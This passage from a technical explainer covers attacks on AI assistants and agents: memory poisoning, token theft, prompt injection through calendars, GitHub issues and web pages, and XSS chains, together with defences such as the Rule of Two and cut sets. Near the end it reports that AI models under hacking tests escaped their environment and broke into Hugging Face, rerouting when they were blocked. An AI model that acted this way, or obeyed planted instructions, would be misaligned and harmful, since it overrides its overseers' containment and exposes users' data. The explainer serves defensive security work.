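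Anthropic fixed this in version 1.1.2321 by making the application fill in the prompt and wait for the user to send it. That protects people who read the whole prompt. Luz also recommends requiring approval before an assistant uses tools in response to the first message. This would interrupt many ordinary chats, but an application could limit the requirement to prompts that came from a link.

The approval message also has to be accurate. The Hacker News describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, which uses the confirmation dialogs of Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat to get users to approve malicious code.

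### Forged requests that write to memory

A hostile page can also send requests in the background without opening the assistant. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how an attacker could use such a request to alter an assistant's memory, the facts and preferences it keeps between conversations.

If a user who is logged in to an assistant visits a hostile page, the page can forge a request to the server address that saves the assistant's memories, causing the server to save the attacker's text. In one example, the text is a false statement that a cryptocurrency wallet is an institution's verified payment address.

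The saved statement has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. When the user asks the assistant for payment instructions, the assistant retrieves the statement and recommends the attacker's wallet. By then the user has probably forgotten the web page. Classic CSRF can also change stored data, but that change usually takes effect when the server processes the request.

The attack can work without the model reading any hostile instructions, because the entry can be a false fact stated in ordinary language. This gives a prompt injection filter very little to detect. The model can then turn that false fact into advice or a tool call in a setting the attacker never had access to.

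An anti-forgery token would prevent the original write. The server puts an unpredictable value in its own page, and the page sends it back with each change. The same-origin policy stops a hostile page from reading the value, so the server rejects that page's request. The server can also check the Origin header, in which the browser identifies the site that made the request. A script on a web page can't change that header. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend both measures, along with restrictive cookie settings and confirmation of important memories. They also recommend that the application record where each memory came from, so that it can trust unconfirmed entries less.

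They present the attack as a constructed scenario, although they cite press reports of similar attacks on AI browsers. CoSnitch is a documented case of the same delayed harm, but the text entered memory differently. Varonis created a web page with hidden instructions and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot saved the instructions in its memory and returned a normal-looking summary. In another demonstration, Varonis used a false memory to make Copilot describe a security flaw as harmless.

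The false memory remained after a password change, until the user deleted it in Copilot's settings. Varonis says a link that runs a prompt automatically could also write to memory, but its researchers focused on using such links to steal data.

In the CoSnitch demonstration, Copilot read a hostile page and followed the page's instructions to remember something. An anti-forgery token wouldn't have stopped this, because Copilot made the change itself and no other site forged a request. To prevent it, Copilot would have needed to ask the user before saving anything based on an outside page's instructions.

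### OpenClaw

Some people run an AI agent, such as the popular open-source OpenClaw, on their own computer and control it through a web page. OpenClaw's gateway, the server program that passes commands to the agent, requires a secret token and by default accepts connections only from the same computer. Any web page open in the user's browser also runs on that computer, so the restriction on outside connections doesn't block it.

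depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces the flaw through three pieces of code. One read the gateway's address from the link that opened the control page. Another connected to that address as soon as the page loaded, and a third included the user's token in the connection. Each was reasonable if the address was correct, but none checked it. A link containing the attacker's address therefore delivered the token to the attacker.

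If the gateway was exposed to the internet, the attacker could log in with the stolen token. For a gateway that accepted only local connections, depthfirst used a second flaw. The gateway communicated through a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages. Browsers don't apply the same-origin policy to WebSockets as they do to ordinary requests, so the server has to check the Origin header itself. OpenClaw's gateway didn't check it, so a script on the attacker's page could connect from inside the victim's browser and present the stolen token.

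OpenClaw normally asked the user before running dangerous commands, and users could confine its commands to a sandbox. The stolen token let the attacker change both settings. Within milliseconds of the victim's visit, the attacker's script turned off the approvals, moved execution out of the sandbox and ran a command on the computer. OpenClaw's developers had designed these safeguards to restrain a misbehaving agent, and the safeguards did not protect against someone with the owner's token. Requiring a separate password to weaken these settings would have limited what an attacker could do with the token.

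The attack didn't involve the model, so it doesn't meet Ma and colleagues' definition of an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, and a more cautious model wouldn't have prevented it. The AI component still mattered because OpenClaw had access to messages, API keys and the computer's command line, which made a stolen token far more useful to an attacker than a stolen login to an ordinary settings page.

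OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw by making the software ask the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists 2026.1.29 as the first repaired version. The Hacker News (2026) dates that version to 30 January. The depthfirst exploit is a research demonstration published after that release.

Confirmation prevents a single click from leaking the token. Checking the Origin header would also have stopped the attacker's page from using a stolen token to connect to a local gateway. But that check works only against browsers. An attacker who uses other software to connect to an exposed gateway can put anything in the header, so the gateway still needs authentication. Local services need it too, because otherwise any program on the computer, or any page that finds a way to connect, can command the agent.

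### Langflow

Attackers have used a related flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI workflows by connecting blocks on a screen. Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* explains how visiting a malicious page could give an attacker control of the victim's Langflow server.

Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) is an exception to the same-origin policy that lets a server allow pages from other sites to read its responses. Langflow allowed every site to do so, even for requests that included the user's cookies. This seemed harmless because most of Langflow's functions also required an access token in a header, which browsers don't add automatically. The cookie that held this token was also set to SameSite=Lax, so browsers didn't send it with background requests from other sites.

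However, Langflow had another cookie, used only to obtain new tokens when the old ones expired. Browsers sent this cookie with requests from any site, and it stayed valid for up to a week. The address that issued new tokens required only this cookie. The hostile page could therefore request new tokens using the victim's cookie, and the permissive CORS setting let it read them in the response. Either an origin allow-list or an anti-forgery token would have stopped the page from getting them.

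With a valid token, the attacker could use a feature that checked users' Python code. Langflow checked a function by running its definition, and Python evaluates parts of a definition, such as default argument values, even if the function is never called. Code in those parts ran on Langflow's server. Before version 1.3.0, the feature required no login, and attackers used it to install botnet software on Langflow servers. Langflow added a login requirement in March 2025, after security researchers reported the problem, but still ran the code without a sandbox, so a stolen login was enough to take over the server.

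Langflow also stores the passwords and API keys that its workflows use to reach databases and other services. It encrypts them, but an attacker who controls the server can easily decrypt them. Companies that kept Langflow on an internal network were vulnerable too, because the requests came from an employee's browser.

Obsidian Security reported the flaw on 29 July 2025. Version 1.6.0 added settings that let owners restrict CORS, but the default configuration remained vulnerable. Obsidian believes the developers were worried about breaking installations that run the web page and the server on different sites. It recommends an anti-forgery token for those installations. A cookie with SameSite=Lax or Strict is enough when the page and server are on the same site. Obsidian prefers to send the refresh token in a header instead of a cookie, so the browser never attaches it automatically.

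Version 1.6.9 was still exploitable by default when Obsidian published its findings on 5 December. Obsidian published partly because owners could already protect themselves by changing the settings, but that didn't help owners who hadn't heard about those settings. The developers planned safer defaults for version 1.7.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the research group Ctrl-Alt-Intel reported in March 2026 that MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored hacking group, had used the flaw to get into target networks. NVD's *CVE-2025-34291 Detail* records that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 21 May and gave US federal agencies until 4 June to act. CSA Singapore's government alert, *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow*, also reports active exploitation.

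### A shared service behind ChatGPT

In September 2026, Check Point Research reported a flaw in the sandboxes where ChatGPT runs code that let an attacker use another person's session without cookies or forged requests. The sandboxes couldn't contact the internet or one another directly, so they obtained software packages through an internal OpenAI service. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a sandbox could attach text to an item on this service, and sandboxes belonging to other accounts could read the text.

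The attacker left instructions there, then gave the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look for them. While answering the victim's next question, ChatGPT also carried out the hidden task and left the results on the package service for the attacker to collect. In Check Point's demonstration, the results included data from the victim's connected Gmail account.

An origin check or an anti-forgery token would not have stopped the attack, because the victim did send the message. The package service needed to keep different accounts' data separate. It could also have let sandboxes download packages without letting them attach text. ChatGPT contributed to the vulnerability by following instructions from the service and having permission to read the victim's mail. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that OpenAI has shut down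 the service that Check Point used.

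## Tools, connected accounts and memory whose permissions combine

The victim in Check Point's package-service attack had given ChatGPT access to Gmail, and OpenAI had given ChatGPT's sandboxes access to a service for downloading software. Both permissions were reasonable, but together they let an attacker read the victim's mail. People usually grant an assistant permissions one at a time, when they connect an account or install a tool, so nobody checks whether the whole set is safe.

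### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route that carried data out. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers, and no single vendor can fix the combination. Willison advises those users never to combine all three capabilities.

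Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a broader version of the same idea. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in any session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, so none of the earlier text is in the prompt. An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them.

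"Changes state" covers actions such as deleting a file or unlocking a door. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed this addition because the trifecta covers only data theft. The same post describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study that supports both rules' assumption that some injections will succeed. The study tested 12 published defences, adjusting its attacks after each failure. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks.

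### Three tools in one assistant

Suppose a software company gives its support assistant three tools. The first reads a public page where anyone can report a problem, the second looks up customer records, and the third posts replies on that page. An attacker can write a report containing hidden instructions.

| Tools connected | What the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|
| Reports and customer records | Mislead the employee who reads the answer |
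| Reports and public replies | Post spam or false advice in the company's name |
| Customer records and public replies | Nothing by this route, though the assistant could publish a record by mistake |
| All three | Make the assistant look up a customer and publish the record |

In the last row, every tool works as its developer intended. The records tool returns data to an authorised caller, and the reply tool posts the text it receives. Neither tool checks whether text from a customer record is about to be posted publicly. The orchestration code could make that check, for instance by requiring an employee to approve any reply the assistant writes after opening a record.

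A real tool can have more than one of the three properties. A tool that fetches web pages brings in untrusted content, and it can also send data out in the address it requests. An email account can have all three, since strangers write to it, it holds private messages, and the assistant can send mail from it. Even the first row of the table is safe from leaks only if the page showing the answer doesn't load images from other sites.

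The number of combinations also grows quickly. If a user has four tools that read private data, five that read strangers' text and three that write where strangers can look, there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 ways to complete the trifecta. A fourth tool of the last kind adds another 20. Its maker can't test these combinations because it doesn't know what else the user has installed.

### A calendar entry as an outgoing message

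In January 2026, the security company Miggo published an attack on Google's assistant Gemini that sent nothing to an outside address. Gemini could read its user's calendar and add events to it. The attacker sent the user an invitation with instructions in the description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether Saturday was free.

To answer, Gemini read the relevant events, including the attacker's. It followed the instructions, summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. It told the user only that the time was free. With many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

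Calendar sharing settings made Gemini's tool for creating events a way to communicate with other people. A developer checking for outgoing channels might have overlooked this tool because it seems to write only to the user's own calendar. Filters on links and images would have missed the leak, since the summary never left Google's calendar service. Google also had a separate model for detecting malicious prompts, but the instructions looked like something a user might ask for.

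Nothing checked whether the people who could see the new event could also see the private meetings. Gemini could have made new events private by default, or shown the user the full description and who could see it before saving the event. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Google confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it.

The Hacker News reports that researchers at the security company Praetorian similarly got an assistant to write its hidden prompt into form fields. Praetorian concludes that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to is a potential exfiltration channel. This is true if the attacker can read what the model wrote, so a developer needs to know who can read each place a tool writes to. Those readers can change even if the assistant doesn't, for example when a company gives a contractor access to its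 logs.

### How one tool's output steers another

An application that uses MCP puts the descriptions of all its connected tools into the model's context, alongside the results of earlier calls. A web page fetched through one server can therefore lead the model to send email through another, even though the two servers never communicate. Shi and colleagues point out that MCP doesn't enforce any defence against this and in effect relies on the model to prevent it. In the aws-mcp-server demonstration, for example, a comment in a code file altered later calls to a cloud tool.

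Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) documents a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. A single MCP server gave the assistant access to both public and private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. On a demonstration account, the researchers filed an issue containing instructions, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

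Claude read the issue and copied information from the account's private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the account holder's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop, the application used, asks for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

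Invariant Labs argues that GitHub couldn't fix this alone, because the server's code had no flaw and the user had authorised every call. An access token restricted to the public repository would still have stopped this attack. Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid for many agents and proposes a rule, enforced by its own security product, that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have blocked Claude's first request for a private repository.

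It would also stop a programmer from having the assistant copy a fix from one project to another. It covers only GitHub, but a rule for combined tools has to cover every connected tool. If the user had also connected a mail server, an attacker could have used the same issue to tell Claude to fetch private messages and put them in the pull request, without opening a second repository.

### Memory between sessions

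The Rule of Two applies to one session at a time, so it works only if nothing hostile passes from one session to the next. Stored memory can carry a hostile instruction into a later session, as the CoSnitch and ZombieAgent demonstrations showed.

Suppose that on Monday an assistant summarises a web page. It can save notes to its memory but has no access to private data. On Thursday, in a new session, it reads the company's confidential sales figures and emails a report to a manager, without opening any outside content. Each session appears to have only two of Meta's properties. But Monday's page contained an instruction to remember that the user always copies reports to an address, which belongs to the attacker. On Thursday the application loads that memory as if it were the user's own preference, and the assistant sends the figures to the attacker.

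To solve this, the application has to record that the note came from an outside page and count Thursday's session as having untrusted input. That session then has all three properties, so a person has to approve the email. Counting the saved note as a change of state wouldn't solve the problem, because Monday's session would still have only A and C. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) recommend labeling memories by origin and isolating them from one another.

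Memory can also carry private data into a session that otherwise has none. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack in which injected text made Gemini open a web address containing the user's saved information, such as name, job and location. Google's protections against leaks through images didn't cover the browsing tool, and Gemini didn't ask for confirmation. Google has since fixed the flaw.

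An application could refuse to remember anything from outside pages, but some products are designed partly to remember such content. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Willison, its ChatGPT Atlas browser has an optional feature that remembers details of the pages a user visits and uses them in later chats. Users can view and archive these memories, but a false preference worded like an ordinary one would be easy to miss.

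### Browser agents and the same-origin policy

Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are agentic browsers, which let a model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The agent usually works in a browser where the user is already logged in to many sites. The same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but it doesn't stop the agent from copying what it reads on one site into a form on another. An attacker can therefore plant text on the second site that gets the agent to copy over data from the first, which a script on the second site couldn't read.

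In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with imitation websites and invented personal data. The agent first did a task on a page with private information, such as a bank account or an airline booking. It then did a harmless task on another site, such as replying to a post, where the researchers had planted instructions to include the private information. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data the instructions requested.

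Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 92 of 150. The rate depended heavily on the second site. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs when that site was a form written entirely by the attacker, but in 12 of 30 on an imitation of GitHub. In these tests, the private information was already in the agent's history, so the attack didn't have to make the agent find it.

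Agents that visited the two sites one after the other leaked nothing without planted instructions. But in BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, data crossed between sites even without an attacker. The researchers put one site's page in a frame inside another site's page and asked the agent to summarise everything and enter the summary in a text box. The agent included the framed page's data in the summary every time.

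It's debatable whether this breaks the policy, since the user asked for a summary of the whole page. A person who copied the framed text by hand wouldn't break it. But a user may not realise that part of the page belongs to another site, and the outer site normally can't read that part. Wang and colleagues also built a version of BrowserOS that labels text by origin and asks the user before writing it to a different site. This version eliminated the leaks in their tests and was about 2% to 6% slower.

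Google's browser team had anticipated the problem. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that a compromised agent with no restrictions would in effect bypass Site Isolation, Chrome's mechanism for keeping sites apart. For each task, Chrome's design has a list of sites the agent may read and a list of those where it may also click and type. A component that never sees web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. The model doesn't receive frames from unlisted sites, which should prevent the frame leak when the framed site is unrelated to the task.

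The first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Even the full design allows data to move between listed sites, because many tasks require it. In Parker's example, an agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on another site. If a task needs both a user's email and a public forum, an attacker could still use a forum post to request the email. Chrome therefore uses a separate model to check that each action serves the user's goal, and it asks the user to confirm purchases, messages and other important actions.

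An attacker may also want the agent to click a button rather than copy data. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, asked agents to summarise a page on one site. A two-sentence note on the page said the work was blocked until an access review was cleared and instructed the reader to choose the default positive option. The agents followed a link to another site and pressed "Approve access", which gave an outside program access to the user's account. In a second test, a note led the agents to register a web address where a service would send the account's future billing events.

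The agents, running Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs without a defence. In the 92 runs where the note was harmless, they never attempted it. An anti-forgery token wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent opened and submitted the service's genuine form. The laboratory test used a simulated service that performed no login and issued no real access.

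Hossen then had the service compare each request with what the user's task had named before the agent started. It rejected the request in all 70 attack runs and allowed the action in all 73 runs where the task had asked for it. Adding the same policy to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt instead still let through 7 of 10 attacks on the approval page. However, if a user asks the agent to complete whatever setup steps a guide lists, the check in code rejects the address in the guide even when it's legitimate, and the user has to repeat the request with the address included. The service also needs to receive the task's permissions through a channel that web pages can't alter.

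### Harm the rules miss

The trifecta would not flag an assistant that can do damage but can't send anything out. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, an August 2025 study, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair used calendar invitations to hijack Gemini (Constantinescu, 2025, *Gemini AI Compromised Through Malicious Calendar Invites, Researchers Warn*). Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports that they could steal email and control smart-home devices, and that Google says it has fixed the flaw. An attacker can change a stranger's heating or lights without getting any data back.

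The Rule of Two covers this case if the developer counts the home as a sensitive system. A developer who takes property B to mean only private data could classify a smart-home assistant as having just A and C, and let it run unsupervised. Meta's example of a safe agent with A and C works in a test environment, where its actions don't affect anything important.

An agent with only A and B can still mislead its user. Meta classifies misinformation in an answer as a lower-consequence outcome, but Hossen's results suggest it can be more serious. After the service blocked the agents' attempts to approve access, 49 of 53 final answers listed the approval as a next step for the user. A user who followed that advice would have given the attacker the access that the service had just stopped the agent from granting.

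Both rules also describe an agent's permissions at one moment. In Hossen's experiment, the Rule of Two would have sent the approval to a person because it changed state. But if the agent had already approved the outside program, that program could have read the account directly from then on, and a count of the agent's own permissions in the next session wouldn't include that access. Users also add permissions gradually, by connecting another account or choosing "Always Allow". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. The count therefore has to be repeated whenever someone adds a tool, changes who can see its output or approves an outside program.

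### What following the rules costs

Meta considers three ways to restrict a hypothetical assistant that reads and answers email. The first is to process only messages from trusted senders, but then the assistant ignores new customers and remains vulnerable if an attacker takes over a friend's account. The second is to keep it away from the real inbox, which defeats its purpose. The third is to let it write only to trusted recipients or have the user approve each draft. User approval is the most practical option, though the user has to read every draft carefully.

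These restrictions limit some applications more than others. Meta suggests that a travel assistant ask before booking anything, which most travellers would probably want anyway. A research assistant that visits arbitrary sites would work in a browser with none of the user's logins, so it couldn't read subscription journals through the user's account. A programming agent with access to production systems would read only material from trusted authors, which rules out much of the public documentation programmers rely on.

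Developers usually require human approval when a task needs all three properties, but frequent requests can lead people to click through them or choose "Always Allow". Meta also acknowledges that approvals can be disruptive or ineffective in background jobs. Developers can reduce the number of requests by asking only when text from an untrusted source could influence an important action, but the software must then track where the text came from.

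Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. The agent could research a topic on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before opening the company's files. The user would get a report based on both, and an instruction the agent read on the web couldn't make it send the files anywhere. This works only if the switch turns off every tool that writes where outsiders can read, including a shared calendar, and the application saves nothing from the session to memory that a later session would trust. The agent also can't look anything up online after it has seen the files, even if they raise a new question.

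## How small flaws join into a full compromise

Ordinary software flaws can combine in the same way as permissions. In June 2026 the security company Quarkslab described such an attack in a post by Norak. During an authorised test of a client's live system, its testers started with a low-privileged account and gained an administrator's by combining several flaws that Quarkslab considers modest.

Quarkslab doesn't identify the client. It demonstrates the attack on FailMed AI, an imitation medical assistant it built in a laboratory. The model from the original test was no longer available, so the copy uses one customised to reproduce the findings. The copy shows how the flaws combine, but not how often an unmodified model would comply with the attack.

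### Five flaws and one click

The application put no limit on prompts, so the testers could send a large prepared set and look for odd responses. The model would include markup in its answer if asked. The page treated HTML in the answer as code, and no content security policy blocked scripts. At this stage the testers could run a script only in their own conversation, a weakness known as self-XSS.

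The script could also read the login cookie, because the server hadn't set HttpOnly, the flag that hides a cookie from scripts. To steal another person's cookie, the testers had to get the script into that person's browser, and they could use the conversation's address to do it. The application had no share button, but every conversation had a predictable address, and the server returned the conversation to any logged-in user who requested it.

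An attacker could therefore save the script in a conversation and send an administrator a link to that conversation. When the administrator opened the link, the script would run in the administrator's session and send the cookie to the attacker's server. The attacker could then use the cookie to log in as the administrator and control the whole platform.

| Flaw | What it gives an attacker alone | What it adds to the chain |
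|---|---|---|
| The model repeats markup on request | An oddly formatted answer | Puts the script in the answer |
| The page treats HTML in answers as code | Nothing, unless harmful markup gets into an answer | Makes the script run |
| The site has no content security policy | Nothing, without a script to block | Lets the script run and contact the attacker |
| Scripts can read the login cookie | Nothing, without a script to read it | Turns a running script into a stolen login |
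| The server doesn't check who owns a conversation | Other patients' conversations | Brings the script into another user's browser |

Researchers found a similar combination in Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. According to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), prompt injection and cross-site scripting together exposed session cookies. Lenovo has patched the vulnerability.

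### Condition graphs and cut sets

Phillips and Swiler introduced the term "attack graph" in 1998, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). The nodes of such a graph are the states a system can be in during an attack. For the Quarkslab chain, it's simpler to draw the conditions that the attack needs. Every one of them must hold:

```
The attacker logs in as the administrator
├─ A script runs in the administrator's session
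│  ├─ M: the model repeats the attacker's markup
│  ├─ H: the page treats that markup as code
│  ├─ P: no policy blocks the script
│  ├─ O: the server opens the conversation to the administrator
│  └─ V: the administrator opens the link
└─ K: scripts can read the login cookie
```

In symbols, takeover = M ∧ H ∧ P ∧ O ∧ V ∧ K, where ∧ means "and".

A cut set is a group of fixes that together break every path to the harmful outcome. It is minimal if leaving out any of its fixes would reopen a path. This graph has only one path, and removing any one condition breaks that path, so the graph has six minimal cut sets of one fix each.

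Some of these cuts are harder to make in practice than on the graph, as Matsuoka (2026) points out about a similar graph in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Removing M relies on the model never repeating harmful markup, and removing V relies on people never opening a link. Code outside the model can enforce the other four cuts.

The ownership check protects other patients from the script, but it doesn't protect administrators if it lets them open any conversation. Quarkslab suggests that the victim might be an administrator who reviews flagged conversations, a job that requires this access. Random addresses wouldn't protect administrators either, because attackers know the addresses of conversations they started.

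### A second path through an image

Quarkslab's testers also found a way to leak data without a script. The page displayed Markdown images from any site, so a prompt could make the model leak a summary of the patient's medical data in an image's URL, as in EchoLeak. The attacker would have to persuade the patient to submit the prompt.

This path needs M again, since the model has to write the markup. It also needs the page to load images from addresses in the answer (R), no policy that blocks images from the attacker's site (I), and a victim who submits the prompt (D). With ∨ for "or", the two paths together are:

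harm = (M ∧ H ∧ P ∧ O ∧ V ∧ K) ∨ (M ∧ R ∧ I ∧ D)

M is now the only condition whose removal breaks both paths. Every other minimal cut set consists of one condition from each path, which gives 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. Without V and D, which depend on how people behave, 4 × 2 = 8 pairs remain.

Encoding HTML, checking ownership or hiding the cookie would each have stopped the takeover. But all three together would still leave the image path open, because the page itself turns the Markdown into an image and the patient's own browser loads it.

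A single content security policy can restrict both scripts and images, so it can remove P and I together. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (2019) states the general form of this problem, which it traces to work on attack graphs by Jha and colleagues. Each step in the graph is labeled with the kind of attack it uses, and each kind has a cost to disable. The task is to find the lowest-cost set of labels whose removal disconnects the attacker's starting point from the goal. One label can appear on many steps, so the lowest-cost repair may need far fewer fixes than the number of steps it removes.

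Matsuoka applies cut sets to a larger imagined attack, in which many AI agents carry a hidden rule to delete data. Six conditions are common to every version of the attack, including the agents' authority to delete things and the failure of backups and other recovery measures. Removing any one of them is enough. If a company can't do that, it has to stop the attack from reaching large numbers of agents, which it can do in three ways:

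- The rule comes with the software, and a widely distributed message activates it.
- An attacker plants the rule later, for instance in shared memory, and a message activates it.
- Infected agents pass the attack to one another.

Blocking the activating message closes the routes through software and memory, but the company still has to stop agents from infecting each other. If it doesn't block the message, it also has to check the software and control what gets into memory. Scanning new software thoroughly is the most familiar of these measures, but on its own it would leave the other two routes open.

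### What a script can do without the cookie

HttpOnly stops a script from copying the login cookie. But the script still runs in a page where the victim is logged in, so it can send requests to the server as the victim. The attacker can't log in from another computer, but can still read or change anything the page can while the page stays open.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) documents this kind of attack on the AI chatbot of the researchers' own business bank, which is unnamed. The chatbot displayed HTML in its answers, and the bank had no content security policy to stop a script. The researchers' script made requests to the bank's API in the customer's session, without stealing a cookie. In the demonstration, it only fetched the customer's email address and sent it to an outside server. The researchers believe multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying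 the account, but they didn't test this.

This attack also didn't need a shared conversation. The researchers hid the script in white text in a PDF invoice, which a customer might upload to add a new payee, and in another version they split it across the reference text of two one-cent payments. European payment rules don't allow angle brackets in these references, which makes it hard to deliver a script this way to an ordinary website. But the rule works only if nothing later in the process rebuilds the characters, and the researchers wrote them as abbreviations that the model converted back. In the payment demonstration, the researchers repeated some of the instructions in their own prompt, so it doesn't fully show that an ordinary question about transactions would have triggered the attack.

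An ownership check would not have helped here, because the script appeared in the customer's own conversation. Encoding the chatbot's answers stopped the attack. The researchers reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and confirmed two days later that the bank appeared to be encoding every answer.

The table applies this to FailMed AI, on the assumption that each fix works perfectly. It includes the simplest attack, in which someone uses the predictable addresses to read other patients' conversations.

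| Fix | Cookie theft | Script acts in the open session | Image leak | Reading others' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode HTML in answers | Stopped | Stopped | Open | Open |
| Hide the cookie from scripts | Stopped | Open | Open | Open |
| Block remote images | Open | Open | Stopped | Open |
| Policy restricting scripts and images | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Open |
| Ownership check | Stopped, except where staff may open any conversation | Stopped, with the same exception | Open | Stopped |

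An attacker can read other people's conversations without involving the model, so even a model that never followed a hostile instruction wouldn't prevent this. The server needs the ownership check whatever other defenses the company adds.

If staff have no special access, the company can cover all four columns with two fixes, the ownership check and either a block on remote images or the policy. The policy is better because it also protects staff who review conversations. It would still help if the assistant later started reading outsiders' documents, as the bank's did.

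Quarkslab recommends the ownership check and a strict policy, but considers proper validation and encoding of the model's output the most important fix. Adding a third fix is sensible even though two would be enough in theory, because policies can have gaps. EchoLeak got past one by using a permitted site.

### Why layers of filters disappoint

Companies often respond to prompt injection by adding filters to, for example, the user's prompt, the documents the model reads, its tool calls and its answers. These filters make a condition such as M less likely to hold but don't rule it out, and the attacker can keep trying.

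Suppose that an application has four filters and each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, an attack gets past all four with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. For 1,000 attempts, this is about 9.5%.

In practice, filters often miss the same attacks, particularly if their developers trained them on similar examples. Suppose that all four filters miss the 1% of attacks that use an encoding none of them can read. If each filter independently misses about 9.1% of the other attacks, its overall miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of an attack getting past all four is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091⁴, or about 1 in 99.

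| Attempts | Chance of success, independent filters | Chance of success, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |

With the shared blind spot, ten attempts give an attacker about the same chance of success as 1,000 did without it. Testing each filter separately wouldn't reveal the difference, since each misses 10% of attacks in both cases. A fifth filter of the same quality would reduce the 9.5% to about 1%, but it would barely change the last column if it couldn't read the encoding either.

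These calculations also treat every attempt as independent of earlier ones, but a real attacker learns from failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes attacks refined in this way.

The application's design determines how many attempts an attacker gets. Someone attacking Copilot by email has to send a new message for each attempt, and each message may attract attention. Quarkslab's testers could experiment in their own conversation, with no limit on prompts. They needed the model to produce the script only once, because the server saved the answer. An administrator who opened the link would see only the successful version.

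Limiting an attacker to 20 attempts would reduce the chance of success to 0.2% if the filters are independent, but only to about 18% if they share a blind spot. The attacker could also get around the limit by opening more accounts.

Automation makes repeated attempts easy. Matsuoka reports that in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days, with no human directing the individual steps. The models combined several weaknesses, including exposed passwords and two flaws in how datasets were processed. When one route for sending data or commands failed, they switched to another. They also tried to use Hugging Face's automated build system to find more passwords, but rules about what could run there blocked them.

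A correct ownership check rejects an unauthorized request no matter how many times an attacker repeats it. A company with a limited budget should therefore use such checks to break each attack path where it can, and use filters mainly to reduce the number of attacks that reach those checks.

### Scoring flaws one at a time

Companies commonly decide which flaws to repair first by severity score. Most of the scores out of 10 in published advisories come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws individually. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the nonprofit that manages the system, warns that the base score measures severity and that companies shouldn't use it alone to assess risk.

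Scoring flaws separately can hide how serious they are in combination. In FIRST's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects if a user interacts with it. Another gives complete control of the computer, but only to someone with a local account. Together they give a remote attacker complete control. FIRST lets analysts score the chain by combining the easiest way in with the worst result, and asks them to list the individual scores beside the combined one. This is guidance rather than a formal part of the scoring system, so a chain goes unscored if the analyst doesn't consider it.

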